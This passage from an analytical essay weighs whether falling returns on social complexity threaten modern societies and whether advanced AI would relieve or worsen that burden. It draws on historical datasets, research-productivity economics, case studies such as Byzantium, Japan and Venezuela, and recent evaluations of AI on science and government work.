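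They took polities at each level of overall complexity and averaged their scores on this second combination. As complexity increased, the average fell, then rose, then fell again. It would have stayed flat if all nine measures had grown in step. So polities on average grew mostly in size, then mostly in their ability to handle information, then mostly in size again. Shin and colleagues call the first turning point the Scale Threshold and the second the Information Threshold. They suggest that a polity without good records eventually gets too big to manage, and that writing and money then let it grow further. Kohler, Bird and Wolpert, in *Social Scale and Collective Computation*, go further and say that crossing the Information Threshold "allows more or less unlimited growth in scale".

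This is the best historical support for the idea that a new information technology can let societies outgrow their old limits. A tax collector with written records can track far more households than one who relies on memory, and an official with advanced AI might similarly manage systems that nobody can follow unaided.

The support is limited, since a state might acquire scribes because it has become rich rather than grow large because it has scribes. It is hard to tell which came first in the paper's own example, the Kansai region of Japan. The region passed the Information Threshold between about 400 and 500, and by 600 it had a national treasury and a script modelled on Chinese, but its rulers were also expanding their territory during those two centuries.

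The Inca Empire is a more awkward case because it passed the Information Threshold with one of the lowest scores for information processing. It scored low because it had neither writing nor money and kept its records on knotted cords. Evidently a state could become very large without writing or money. The sample has only six regions in the Americas and leaves out the Maya and the Aztecs, so nobody knows how unusual the Inca were.

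The result is also hard to extend to AI. If writing and money allow more or less unlimited growth, a society that has them doesn't need another breakthrough in information technology. There might be a third threshold that only industrial societies reach, but the data stop before industrialisation and can't show one.

Shin and colleagues hypothesize that some societies may have collapsed because their ability to handle information lagged behind their size, but they say Seshat is still too small to test this. *The cultural evolution and ecology of institutions* similarly attributes many cases in which societies shrank to a failure to develop new institutions for controlling larger areas. On both accounts, these societies had too little of a particular kind of complexity, whereas Tainter thinks societies collapse because they have more complexity than it is worth. An advocate of advanced AI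 might do better to rely on these accounts than on Tainter's, since they imply that a society short of information processing needs more of it.

### Whether states grow more fragile with age

The third quantitative study comes closest to testing what Tainter predicts. In *The vulnerability of aging states*, Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2023) asked whether states become more likely to end as they get older. They used survival analysis, which doctors use to study how the risk of death changes with age. If the risk were constant, a 150-year-old state would be as likely as a new one to last another century. Samuel Arbesman had found a constant risk in an earlier study of 42 ancient empires.

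Scheffer and colleagues had more data, with 324 states from a list Kemp compiled and 291 polities from Seshat. In both sets, the risk rose steeply over roughly the first two centuries and then levelled off. A person's risk of death, by contrast, keeps doubling every six or seven years.

The main weakness is the broad definition of an end. In *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset*, Kemp (2024) says that an end date may mark a full collapse, a new form of government or just a new ruling family. His example of a new form of government is Rome's change from republic to empire, when Rome was, in Tainter's terms, gaining complexity. The researchers report, in an article reprinted by the Bangladesh Post, that the pattern held when they left out dynasties, but that removes only one kind of false collapse. Kemp also excluded 30 polities whose dates or status as states were too uncertain, including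 the Maya, one of Tainter's three main cases.

If the result holds, it counts against the view that states fall through bad luck alone, since bad luck should strike down old states no more often than young ones. Timothy Kohler, a co-author, told Washington State University that droughts and catastrophes are often just triggers, and that whether they cause a collapse depends on conditions inside the society. Tainter says much the same.

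But the study doesn't favour falling returns over other internal causes. Scheffer and colleagues list increasing complexity as one possible mechanism, along with environmental damage, growing inequality and extractive institutions, and don't test them against each other. Competition within the elite can produce a similar pattern. In the computer model described in *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states*, a growing population gradually fills the available elite positions, and the state then breaks down. In states after the first generation, this takes around 200 years. Thirty percent of the simulated states ended this way, including all the largest empires, and neighbours annexed the others. The modeller built this mechanism into the model, so the result shows only that Turchin's theory can account for the timing as well as Tainter's can.

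The levelling-off of risk after two centuries could still fit Tainter's theory, which implies that a state's risk should keep rising as its returns fall. If some states are sturdier than others, the weak ones will fall early and most of the old ones will be sturdy. The average risk could then level off even if every state was becoming more fragile.

Two other findings are broadly consistent with this. *Cliopatria*, a database of political maps, covers nearly 700 large polities from the past 5,400 years. Most lasted only a few centuries, and the biggest lasted no longer than the rest. Size and complexity usually rise together, so added complexity does not seem to have helped states last much longer. *Loss of resilience preceded transformations* (2021) reports that the Pueblo societies of the American Southwest, to which the Chacoans belonged, recovered more slowly from disturbances before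 major upheavals. Violence also increased in those periods, as did inequality in some cases. The slower recovery fits Tainter's account, and the rising inequality fits Kemp's.

### Byzantium

The Byzantine Empire is the standard example of a state that deliberately simplified itself and survived. Its government began economising before the Arab conquests, when the emperor Heraclius halved official salaries in about 615, during a disastrous war with Persia. After the conquests, the government gave generals control over the provinces and minted far fewer of the copper coins that people used for everyday trade. It kept a central tax administration, a reliable gold coin and a capital with excellent walls. By 1025 the empire was larger than at any time since the Arab conquests.

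In the toy model of falling returns, a society that cuts its complexity from 225 to 100 raises its surplus from 75 to 100 without a new energy source or invention. Byzantium suggests that a real state can do something similar. If so, falling returns don't always end in the loss of the state, and premise (3), which says that only advanced AI can restore the returns in time, leaves out the possibility of cutting complexity.

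The historians Warren Treadgold and John Haldon disagree about how deliberate the simplification was. Treadgold, whose work Tainter's account draws on, thinks the government settled its soldiers on farmland as a matter of policy. Haldon finds little evidence for this and thinks the change came gradually. The empire was also lucky, because civil wars among the Arabs gave it time to recover. Although its government never fell, Tainter himself came to count the seventh century as a collapse.

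Byzantium is a flawed model for today because most of the people who left the cities of Anatolia could live by farming, while most people in a modern city could not. A modern government would have to simplify in some other way, perhaps by cutting rules and administration while protecting the supply of food and power, but the Byzantine case doesn't show that this would work.

### What would confirm or sink the theory

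None of the three quantitative studies measures the returns on complexity, so none can confirm or refute premise (2). Economists have measured the returns on modern research, but those figures can't explain why people left the Maya cities. To test the premise, researchers would have to estimate, century by century, how complex a number of societies were, how many resources their complexity used and what people got from it.

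In *The Computational Power of a Human Society*, Wolpert and Harper (2025) say that social complexity is notoriously hard to measure and propose counting a society's different occupations as a practical substitute. They also want to model how much energy a society needs to run and how much it can extract from its surroundings. Inscriptions and tax records might make rough counts of occupations possible for places like Rome and China. The benefits of complexity would be harder to estimate, though skeletons give some idea of how well people ate, and burned layers in the soil can help show how often enemies attacked towns.

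The sample would have to include societies that lasted as well as ones that collapsed, with a measure of inequality for each. Tainter's theory would be strongly confirmed if returns on complexity usually dropped well before a collapse, if societies with equally poor returns survived only when they had something to offset them or a strong neighbour, and if poor returns still predicted collapse among societies that were equally unequal. The theory would be seriously weakened if many societies collapsed while added complexity still brought a net benefit, or if falling returns did not help predict collapse after accounting for inequality and conflict among elites.

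## Whether modern societies are heading for breakdown without advanced AI

Premise (3) is the claim that without advanced AI, nothing else will restore the returns on complexity in time. It supports the argument only if returns are falling now and the fall will lead to breakdown, not just slower growth. Economists have decades of figures relevant to this premise, on what modern societies spend on research and what they get for it. The evidence that returns are falling is much better than the evidence that this will lead to breakdown.

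### Research productivity

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, made the best-known case that returns are falling. (The final version appeared in 2020.) They take the growth rate of whatever researchers are trying to improve and divide it by the number of researchers:

research productivity = growth rate ÷ number of researchers

If growth stays steady while the number of researchers rises, each researcher is adding less to it.

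Their main example is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years, or grows about 35 percent a year. Bloom and colleagues added up the relevant research spending of 30 chipmakers and 11 equipment manufacturers, then divided it by the average income of college-educated men to estimate how many researchers the money could have hired. That number rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. Transistor counts did not grow any faster than before, so research productivity fell by a factor of 18, or 6.8 percent a year. The fall is 8-fold on the most cautious count of research spending and 347-fold if only Intel's is counted, but Intel did only 0.4 percent of the industry's research in 1971, so the Intel figure mostly reflects the company's own growth.

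Other fields look similar. American crop yields grew by a steady 1.5 percent a year between 1969 and 2009, according to Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find*, while research on them grew between sixfold and 24-fold. Across the American economy, research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s and growth has slowed, so research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41. NBER's *Bang for the R&D Buck Is in a Long, Steady Decline* reports that the United States must double its research effort every 13 years just to keep income per person growing at a constant rate. In a century, that would mean about 200 times as much research. The country already spends about 3.5 percent of its income on research, so it can't keep doubling its effort for anything like that long.

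Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects that exponential growth is an odd standard. Chips are now tens of millions of times as dense as in the early 1970s, so it is no surprise that doubling their density again takes many more people. The objection is fair for chips, whose density doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014, so each doubling raised the effort needed for the next by only about 14 percent. It is weaker for the whole economy, where the estimates imply that each doubling of productivity makes further growth at the same rate about eight times as hard.

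### What patents show

Tainter has looked for falling returns to innovation in patent records. In *Complexity and the productivity of innovation*, Strumsky, Lobo and Tainter (2010) used American patent records to test whether innovation is likely to stay as productive as it has been recently, and concluded that the usual optimism may be unwarranted. Gilbert, in *The End of Invention?*, describes a study of three million patents by Tainter and colleagues. In the mid-1970s, individuals or small groups commonly filed for patents. Teams have since grown a great deal, and the number of patents per inventor has dropped.

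Patents per inventor is a poor measure on its own, though. Crouch (2024), in *The Team-Based Reality of Modern Innovation*, reports that the average American patent listed 1.7 inventors in 1976 and 3.2 in 2024. If each inventor's name still appeared on as many patents as before, that change alone would cut patents per inventor by almost half. The drop would reflect lower productivity if three people now do what two used to do, but not if they are inventing things that two people couldn't, or if companies now list contributors they would once have left out.

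Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, use patents to argue against Bloom and colleagues. They point out that slow growth is evidence of scarce ideas only if ideas always turn into growth at the same rate. To study ideas and growth separately, they matched patents to census records covering all private-sector American firms with employees from 1977 to 2021. Patents per research dollar fell among companies listed on the stock market but rose among all firms, by about 50 percent according to Asterisk, though with wide uncertainty. A firm that increased its research spending by 10 percent could expect about 2.5 percent more patents in the late 1970s and nearly 5 percent more by the 2010s.

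Fort and colleagues found a similar rise in breakthrough patents, whose text differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones. This suggests that patents did not multiply simply because they became more trivial. The researchers concede that patents cover only some ideas. Kim and Wang, who also studied American patents, found that average productivity had fallen for both lone inventors and teams.

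Other economists accept that research productivity has fallen but think part of the fall is temporary. In *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, Ekerdt and Wu (2024) argue that as research expands, it draws in less able people, which lowers researchers' average ability. That effect should end once research stops expanding. *The Rising Returns to R&D* (2025) reports that research in American manufacturing raised firms' productivity more effectively in 2018 than in 1976, but that new ideas also made rivals' technologies obsolete, so the gains didn't last as long.

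If Fort and colleagues are right, the problem arises in turning research into products that reach customers. Asterisk blames markets in which productive firms take business from weaker ones less readily than they used to, perhaps because of regulation or the power of established companies. Reform might then restore growth, which would make premise (3) false. Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* points out that adding researchers, human or artificial, is the obvious remedy only if Bloom and colleagues are right.

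But Tainter could accept these findings too. Regulations, patent lawyers and entrenched firms are forms of complexity. If they keep good ideas from reaching customers, the returns on complexity have fallen even though the returns on research have not.

Researchers also disagree about whether discoveries are becoming less important. In 2023, Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk reported that papers and patents had become less disruptive, meaning that later work citing them is more likely to cite their sources too. Critics replied in *Nature* in August 2026 that part of the decline came from database entries with no listed references. INSEAD, where Park works, says that he and his colleagues repeated the analysis with the critics' own data and statistical model and still found a large decline. *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (2026), a catalogue of such studies, includes one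 from 2017 that found the same trend in 2.9 million American patents. The decline is probably real, but it is in the share of work that is disruptive, and the literature has grown so fast that the number of breakthroughs may not have fallen.

### Slower growth in a shrinking population

An extra unit of research probably brings less growth than it used to, but research is still far from a waste. The economists Benjamin Jones and Lawrence Summers estimated in 2020 that, even on cautious assumptions, each dollar spent on research and development in the United States returns at least four dollars to society. This is an average, and the latest dollar may return less. Still, in the toy model of falling returns, a society with returns like these would probably be well short of the peak, so adding complexity would increase its surplus.

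Falling returns to research slow productivity growth but don't reverse it. Suppose productivity is rising by 1 percent a year, and each doubling of productivity makes further growth eight times as hard. If the number of researchers stayed the same for a century, growth would slow to 0.25 percent a year, but productivity would still be about 59 percent higher than at the start.

However, the number of researchers might fall. Fort and colleagues note that in the models Bloom and colleagues favour, long-run improvement in living standards depends entirely on population growth, because only a growing population can keep supplying more researchers. The United Nations expects the world's population to peak in the 2080s. *Ultimate Resource Peaking* warns that the world is already producing fewer potential innovators, and recommends giving far more people an equal chance to become one. Alex Bell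 and colleagues calculated in 2019 that the United States would have four times as many inventors if women, minorities and children from poorer families invented at the rate of white men from rich families. But if research effort has to double every 13 years, a fourfold increase would keep up for only 26 years.

Charles Jones, one of Bloom's co-authors, worked out what happens after the peak in *The End of Economic Growth?* (2022). In the simplest version of his model, growth is proportional to the number of people. If growth starts at a rate g and the population shrinks at a rate n, then growth also shrinks at the rate n, and living standards approach a ceiling:

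final level ÷ present level = e^(g/n)

With growth and population decline both at 1 percent a year, people end up about 2.7 times as rich as they are now. If ideas also become harder to find at the rate estimated for the American economy, people end up only about 1.6 times as rich. Jones calls this outcome the "Empty Planet" because the population gradually disappears while living standards stagnate, though in the model they never fall.

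That last result comes from Jones's assumptions that ideas are never lost and that a power grid is no harder to run with fewer people. If the population shrank by 1 percent a year, eight billion people would become about 54 million after 500 years, which might be too few to staff all the factories and laboratories needed to produce a modern chip. If so, society would become less complex and living standards would fall. But that danger is centuries away, and people might start having more children before then.

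### Whether a society can stand still

The argument against a halt assumes that a society can't stand still, and farming provides some evidence for this. Pests and plant diseases adapt to whatever farmers use against them, so yields would fall if research stopped. Edward Adusei and George Norton found in 1990 that about a third of American research on farm production went into preserving earlier gains. The other two thirds was still available for improvements, so American farming was not close to needing all its research to preserve those gains.

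Antibiotics are a more worrying case, because bacteria become resistant and companies make little money from new drugs. A large 2024 study in *The Lancet* estimated that resistant infections directly caused 1.1 million deaths in 2021, and forecast 1.9 million a year by 2050, partly because there will be more old people. That would be terrible, but it would be about 2 percent of all deaths, and no society would break down because of it. Governments could also pay companies to develop new antibiotics, as several already do.

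### Stagnation and conflict

Stagnation might still cause a breakdown by turning people against one another, as Thiel fears. The economist Benjamin Friedman gave the fullest version of this argument in *The Moral Consequences of Economic Growth* (2005). He thinks people compare their incomes with what they used to earn and with what others earn. When most people are living better than they used to, they care less about getting ahead of their neighbours and become more tolerant and more committed to democracy. When incomes stagnate, they resent minorities and immigrants more. His American examples include the slow growth and racial segregation of the late nineteenth century, and the fast growth and civil rights laws of the 1960s.

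As Friedman acknowledges, the Great Depression doesn't fit his argument. The worst economic failure in American history led to the New Deal, which made the country more generous to the poor. In Germany, the same depression helped bring Hitler to power. Hard times seem to make large political changes more likely, but the direction of those changes depends on other things.

Zero-sum thinking, the belief that one group can gain only at another's expense, is one possible link between slow growth and conflict. *Zero-Sum Thinking and the Roots of US Political Differences* (2023), by Sahil Chinoy, Nathan Nunn, Sandra Sequeira and Stefanie Stantcheva, surveyed about 20,000 Americans and found that those whose families had risen economically were less likely to hold this belief. In international survey data, people who had lived through slow economic growth in their first two decades were more likely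 to think this way. This supports Friedman's mechanism, but the political consequences were mixed. Zero-sum thinkers were more likely to favour strict limits on immigration, and also to favour redistribution and affirmative action. Such thinking might make politics angrier, but a country can have angry politics for a long time without breaking down.

The evidence on actual violence comes mostly from poor countries. In 2004, Edward Miguel and colleagues used changes in rainfall across 41 African countries to estimate that a five-percentage-point drop in economic growth raised the chance of civil conflict the following year by about half. Other economists dispute the result. Even if it is right, it concerns sudden losses in places where many people live close to subsistence, so it is weak evidence about a rich country where incomes stop rising.

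### Japan and Venezuela

Japan is the best-known case of a rich country whose economic growth slowed. Its property and stock market bubble burst around 1990, and over the next three decades income per person grew by less than 1 percent a year. The population began to shrink around 2010, and the government's debt is more than twice the country's annual income. Yet Japan's courts, trains and power stations still work, its life expectancy is about 84, and its murder rate is among the lowest in the world.

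Japan is an imperfect test because much of its apparent stagnation came from ageing. Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues showed in 2023 that output per working-age adult grew slightly faster in Japan than in the United States between 1998 and 2019. Japan could also import ideas and sell its goods to a world that was still growing, an advantage no country would have if growth stopped everywhere. Italy is a more severe example of slow growth, since its income per person was about the same in 2019 as in 2000, but it too could borrow technology from abroad.

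Venezuela's economy shrank by about three quarters between 2013 and 2021, and more than seven million people left. Oil brought in about 95 percent of the country's export earnings. Hugo Chávez, president from 1999 to 2013, had dismissed about 18,000 employees of the state oil company, seized private businesses and imposed price controls that made many goods unprofitable to produce. When the oil price fell in 2014, his successor printed money to cover the deficit, which led to hyperinflation. American sanctions on government borrowing in 2017 and on oil in 2019 made the decline worse, but the economy was already shrinking quickly.

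Scarce ideas can't explain this, because Colombia, next door to Venezuela, had access to the same inventions and kept growing for most of the period. Japan and Venezuela fared differently mainly because of how their governments raised money and what limited their power. Japan borrowed in its own currency, mostly from its own citizens and at very low interest rates. It had many kinds of exports, and its courts protected the firms that produced them. Venezuela depended on oil, and its president could ruin the company that produced it.

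Income per person in Venezuela was lower in 1998 than in the late 1970s, and that long decline probably helped Chávez win his first election. Stagnation may therefore have made the country's later collapse more likely by leading voters to give up on the old parties. The most plausible way for slow growth to ruin a country is by bringing a bad government to power. Advanced AI might prevent this by restoring growth, but so might better protection for courts and central banks, which several countries have achieved without AI.

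### The evidence for Alexander's estimate

Alexander also used Venezuela as his example when he estimated that, without AI, there is more than a 50 percent chance of death or ruin within a century. One detailed reply reviewed the six sources he linked in support and argued that none showed a society going backwards.

One source was about slowing technological progress. Another was about cost disease, the tendency for services like education to get more expensive relative to manufactured goods, which has coexisted with rapid growth for two centuries. A third argued that some definitions of democracy allow for totalitarianism in principle, but not that totalitarianism was becoming more likely. A fourth was about liberals suppressing dissent, but intolerance was normal for most of the past 200 years, and the Soviet Union and China grew quickly while suppressing far more dissent. The fifth was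 an abstract discussion of competition among governments. In the last, Alexander himself argued that falling fertility was less threatening than many people think.

Another reply was that cost disease is a by-product of growth. A haircut takes about as long as it did in 1950, but a barber's pay has to keep up with what the barber could earn elsewhere. As factories become more productive and pay higher wages, haircuts become more expensive compared with televisions. If growth stopped in every industry, cost disease would stop too. This also matters for Tainter's theory, because the rising price of medicine and education can look like a falling return on complexity when part of the increase only reflects rising productivity elsewhere.

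These replies are right about the sources, and they leave very little support for a general decline toward breakdown. But Alexander named synthetic biology as the most likely cause of disaster, and the replies to his links don't address it.

### Engineered pathogens and war

Synthetic biology has become more accessible. In 2017, for example, a Canadian team led by the virologist David Evans announced that it had assembled horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from pieces of DNA ordered by mail. The work cost about $100,000.

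Forecasters disagree about how likely a catastrophe is. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median specialist gave a 3 percent chance that an engineered pathogen would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, and an 8 percent chance that nuclear weapons would. Among forecasters with strong records on other questions, the medians were about 0.8 and 4 percent. These are all far below Alexander's 50 percent, although his estimate also covers milder kinds of ruin. Many of the forecasters presumably expected advanced AI to arrive, so they were not forecasting a world without it.

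Many of the defences against a pandemic need no advanced AI. Companies that sell DNA can check every order and customer, and governments can make this compulsory. Better ventilation and germicidal ultraviolet lamps can clean the air in schools and offices, and reusable respirators can protect the workers who supply food and electricity. Regular genetic testing of sewage can detect a new disease early. Vaccine design is already fast. Moderna designed its Covid vaccine in about two days in January 2020, then needed eleven months to test it and win approval. Better AI might shorten the tests a little, but it would help most against a pathogen that nobody knew how to vaccinate against.

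The main defences against nuclear weapons are political. Treaties and unilateral cuts have reduced the world's stockpile from about 70,000 warheads in 1986 to about 12,000. The danger may now be growing, because the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals expired in February 2026, but the two governments already know how to write such agreements.

Someone who shares Alexander's fears could reply that governments have known about most of these measures for years and have done little. That inaction is a good reason to think the danger will persist, but a weaker reason to think advanced AI is the only remedy, because a government that won't pay for respirators might also ignore an AI that recommended them. This danger still seems the most serious of the routes to breakdown without advanced AI.

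### Tainter's view of the present

Tainter doesn't claim that collapse is near. McKenzie (2025), in *Fragile, impermanent things*, asked him where modern society stands on his curve of declining returns. Tainter answered that he and his friends had also complained in their twenties and thirties of being worse off than their parents, and that he didn't see such discontent leading to a collapse. He called recessions and Covid minor crises by historical standards, and said that people have always muddled through. According to Donald's *Why Complex Societies Collapse*, he thinks there is nothing special about the present. Resilience notes that in interviews in August 2025 and February 2026, he still seemed unwilling to apply his theory to current events.

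Tainter told McKenzie that a collapse today would kill billions of people in a short time. His main worry is energy. In Gilbert's *Fragile & Impermanent*, he says that the period of cheap fossil energy is nearing its end and that societies aren't ready for the direct cost of what they use. According to his lecture slides, *The Fundamental Question of Sustainability*, each unit of energy spent on getting American oil and gas yielded 100 units in the 1940s, 23 in the 1970s and 15 more recently.

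The drop in energy yield is less alarming than it looks, because a yield of 100 to 1 leaves 99 percent of the energy for other uses and a yield of 15 to 1 leaves 93 percent. But that share falls faster at low yields. Tainter gives a ratio of 3 to 2 for tar sands, which would leave only a third.

His own experience also counts against premise (3). In 2008, when oil reached about $140 a barrel, he thought the end might be coming. He is the leading expert on collapse, yet he told McKenzie that he hadn't foreseen fracking, which he believes averted a major crisis. Fracking was an offset that arrived without advanced AI. Another may not arrive in time, but it's hard to be confident that none will, especially now that solar power and batteries have become so much cheaper.

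Tainter predicts slower innovation. In the slides, he says that by the end of the century today's system of innovation will look very different, if it survives in anything like its present form. According to Gilbert's account of his work, this won't end our way of life, but it will change how fast things improve.

### What would settle the matter

Measuring how much of a society's effort goes into maintenance would help more to show whether stagnation leads to breakdown than further studies of research productivity, which would not settle the question. Researchers could extend the old survey of farm research to power grids, hospitals, software and government departments, and repeat it every few years. Premise (3) would look much stronger if the share spent on maintenance rose steadily towards the whole budget. If the share stayed at around a third, a society could stop growing for a long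 time without losing what it had.

Countries with slow growth, low corruption and shrinking populations, like Japan, are the best places to look for early signs of trouble. Power cuts might last longer there despite higher spending, or fewer patients might survive routine operations. Such signs would be worrying even in one country, and much more so in ten. Their absence would be less conclusive, since these countries can still import inventions, and nobody has yet seen invention slow down everywhere at once in the modern world.

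## Whether advanced AI would ease the burden of complexity or add to it

Premise (4) is that advanced AI would restore the returns on complexity. To do that, AI has to save a society more work than it creates, counting the chips and power stations it needs and the new problems it brings. In the toy model of falling returns, AI must raise the benefit of complexity by more than it raises the cost. Some people who accept Tainter's theory think that AI won't do this and that a society with too much complexity should simplify instead.

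### AI as one more layer

Indi Samarajiva, who writes the blog indi.ca, admits that he asks ChatGPT to fix the formatting of quotations he has copied. He could do it himself in five minutes with very little energy, but ChatGPT relies on a worldwide network of chips and data centres. He thinks most uses of AI are like this, bringing marginal gains while adding a huge amount of complexity. He quotes Jim Covello of Goldman Sachs, who expected the industry to spend over $1 trillion within several years and asked what trillion-dollar problem AI would solve. That was a fair question when Covello asked it in about 2024, but models have improved a lot since then, and a technology's most trivial use is a poor guide to its value.

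*Computing, Complexity and Degrowth* (Girard, Rio and Couillet, 2025) applies Tainter's theory to digital technology as a whole. It describes a loop in which computers let societies organise on a larger scale, and the larger societies then need more computers. The loop depends on metals and energy, which are getting harder to obtain. Copper ore, for instance, contains less than half as much metal as it did in the early twentieth century, so each tonne of copper takes more energy to produce.

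Tainter thinks a society in this position can collapse, simplify, or use new resources to support still more complexity. Girard and colleagues largely rule out new resources, because humanity has already crossed six of the nine "planetary boundaries" that environmental scientists have proposed for problems such as climate change and species loss. That leaves simplification as the way to avoid collapse. But crossing these boundaries isn't enough to rule out new resources, since they mark where environmental risks start to rise, and a society could add solar power without running into most of them. Girard and colleagues are themselves cautious about their conclusion, noting that inventions can postpone falling returns and that they have looked at only one sector of the economy.

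Advocates of simplification would start small. They want communities to list the digital tools they depend on, decide together which to give up, and build alternatives before letting go. Their examples include a solar-powered website and a network that Cuban residents built for themselves. They expect little from governments, because a politician who takes away a convenience loses support now for a benefit that comes later. The examples are appealing, but none of them shows how to run a hospital or a tax office with much less computing. Some computing has also made work simpler, as when payroll programs replaced rooms full of clerks.

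Nate Hagens, who hosts The Great Simplification, is more worried about energy and materials. In an episode from early 2026, he discusses an essay by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who compares powerful AI to a country of 50 million geniuses in a data centre. Hagens points out that such a country would need energy and materials to run, and that data centres already outbid other users for electricity, water and land. Amodei imagines economic growth of 10 to 20 percent a year, which would double the economy every four to seven years. Hagens asks whether the geniuses would simply bring humanity to its physical limits sooner. He thinks that if people want to consume more, they will use better tools to do so.

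But Hagens allows that AI could ease the burden instead. He suspects that governments are betting on AI because they see no other way to outgrow their debts, and he says the present system could survive "in some new form" if AI produces a new surplus soon enough. He calls this speculation. Such a surplus would be an offset in Tainter's sense, so Hagens doesn't quite reject premise (4). He asks for restraint, and for governments to negotiate over AI as seriously as they have over nuclear weapons.

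### A century of new problems in a decade

AI could also add to the burden by speeding up invention, as its developers hope. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, the philosopher Will MacAskill asked what would happen if AI packed a century of technological progress into ten years. If the inventions of 1925 to 2025 had all arrived within a decade, about three months would have separated the start of the Manhattan Project from the bombing of Hiroshima, and the 13-day Cuban missile crisis would have lasted little more than a day. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the crisis, said the participants would probably have acted much more aggressively if they had had only a day.

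MacAskill argues that human institutions would not speed up as much as technological change. Suppose new technology now creates ten hard problems for governments each decade, and they solve all ten. If technology advanced ten times as fast, they would face a hundred. If AI advisers let them work three times as fast, they would solve thirty, more than ever before, but leave seventy unsolved.

The figures are invented, and AI advice might speed governments up by more than that. MacAskill expects businesses to adopt it quickly and governments slowly, because governments worry more about privacy, purchasing rules and whether a machine may legitimately make political decisions. On his account, whether AI eases the burden of complexity depends largely on how fast it arrives. He favours growth and suggests about 10 percent a year as a good rate, but he would slow the most rapid AI progress. He also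 thinks helping people start relying on AI advice quickly is among the most important things to do now.

### What AI can already solve

There is now very strong evidence that AI can supply solutions. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the late 1970s about two ways of combining the numbers in a square table into a single number. The determinant takes a manageable amount of arithmetic even for a large table, and the conjecture was that the permanent does not. According to Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), Anthropic's proof shows that computing the permanent of a table with n rows takes at least exp(c(log n)^(4/3)) additions and multiplications, where c is a constant. That grows faster than any fixed power of n. OpenAI's bound is slightly weaker. Both proofs have versions in Lean, a program that checks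 each logical step.

A day later OpenAI settled a question from the late 1960s about how fast the work of multiplying two such tables has to grow with their size, n. The answer is n^(9/4). In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) writes that he had never expected proving any such lower limit to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP, the most famous open problem in his field.

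These theorems don't directly reduce anyone's workload, because they mostly prove that certain shortcuts don't exist. They matter here because Bloom and colleagues found that each research advance takes more researchers than the last, and AI has now answered questions that specialists had failed to answer for about half a century. If it could do the same for crops, drugs and batteries, it would offset a very large part of the growing need for researchers.

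AI can already do much of the routine work of science. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished problems from specialists in theoretical physics. One is to find the timing of an effect in a model of a black hole. Solving it requires finding a paper on a similar case in five dimensions, reworking the equations for four, and writing a program to solve them. A physicist who co-wrote that paper took about a day. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, working without hints, got 49 of the 50 problems right at an average cost of under $3 each. The researchers first marked several more of its answers wrong, then found that the errors were in the human solutions. An expert's day costs hundreds of dollars, so AI does this kind of work for around a hundredth of the cost.

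The price is also falling. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that the cost of reaching a given score on a benchmark, or standard test, has dropped 13-fold a year. The cost of getting 75 percent on a set of PhD-level science questions fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents within 18 months. The decline slows from about 75-fold a year when a level of performance is new to about 5-fold a year two years later.

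Cheaper AI thinking lowers the cost of a finished job only to the extent that thinking made the job expensive. One reader of the article, commenting as Mira, called the remaining cost the "price of trust", meaning the retries, the checks and the person who signs off. Suppose a planning decision takes $10 of AI and $90 of checking by officials. A 13-fold drop in the price of AI cuts the total from $100 to about $91. A second 13-fold drop saves another 71 cents.

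### From checkable problems to governing

A computer can check a Lean proof, and the physics problems all had numerical answers. Few of the problems that worry Homer-Dixon or Atreides have solutions that can be checked this way, since a policy such as a pension reform has no known correct answer to compare it with.

Chandra and colleagues say that a problem like theirs exists only after a physicist has built a theory, asked a good question about it and turned the question into a calculation. In their experience, current agents are poor at choosing interesting questions and at switching to an easier one when stuck. Of the 50 problems, the only one that no model solved was to find an equation that would produce a curve of a given shape, and the solver had to bend the stated rules a little. That problem is closer to an official's daily work than the other 49 are.

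*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) argues that there is a "growing chasm" between how AI performs on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. Its evidence includes an experiment reported in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). Agents were given the central questions of two unpublished papers, six days, and $3,000 for using the model, plus computing for experiments. They did all the engineering without help and proposed hypotheses much like those of the papers' authors. But they tested these hypotheses on tiny or artificial datasets, stuck with approaches that weren't working, and answered criticism by adding caveats. They stopped with more than half the money unspent. The original papers' authors rejected both of the agents' papers outright, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

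The sample was only two papers, and the graders knew that an AI had done the work. The main runs used Claude Opus 4.8, which is no longer among the most capable models, so newer ones may already do better. The failures still matter because a government department needs the judgment the AI lacked about when evidence is good enough and when to abandon a plan.

Even good answers take time to have effects. Kapoor and colleagues expect AI's effects to come only as fast as people and organisations can change. AI may find new drugs quickly, but trials in patients take years. They don't conclude that AI will achieve little. They want to know how to make trials faster, and they think slowing change can provide valuable time, as long as the aim doesn't become protecting existing arrangements. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) gives a reason for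 hospitals to be slow. A tool for predicting sepsis did well in its developer's own tests, but in real hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and gave doctors large numbers of false alarms.

Trials in government have so far given mixed results. The UK's Government Digital Service gave 20,000 officials an AI assistant for three months in late 2024, and they reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day. A separate evaluation at the Department for Business and Trade, published in 2025, found no evidence that the time saved had made the department more productive. Staff using AI produced slides faster but less well, and analysed data more slowly and less accurately. Today's models would surely analyse the data better. It is harder to say whether a department would get more done, because officials who can write memos faster may just write more of them.

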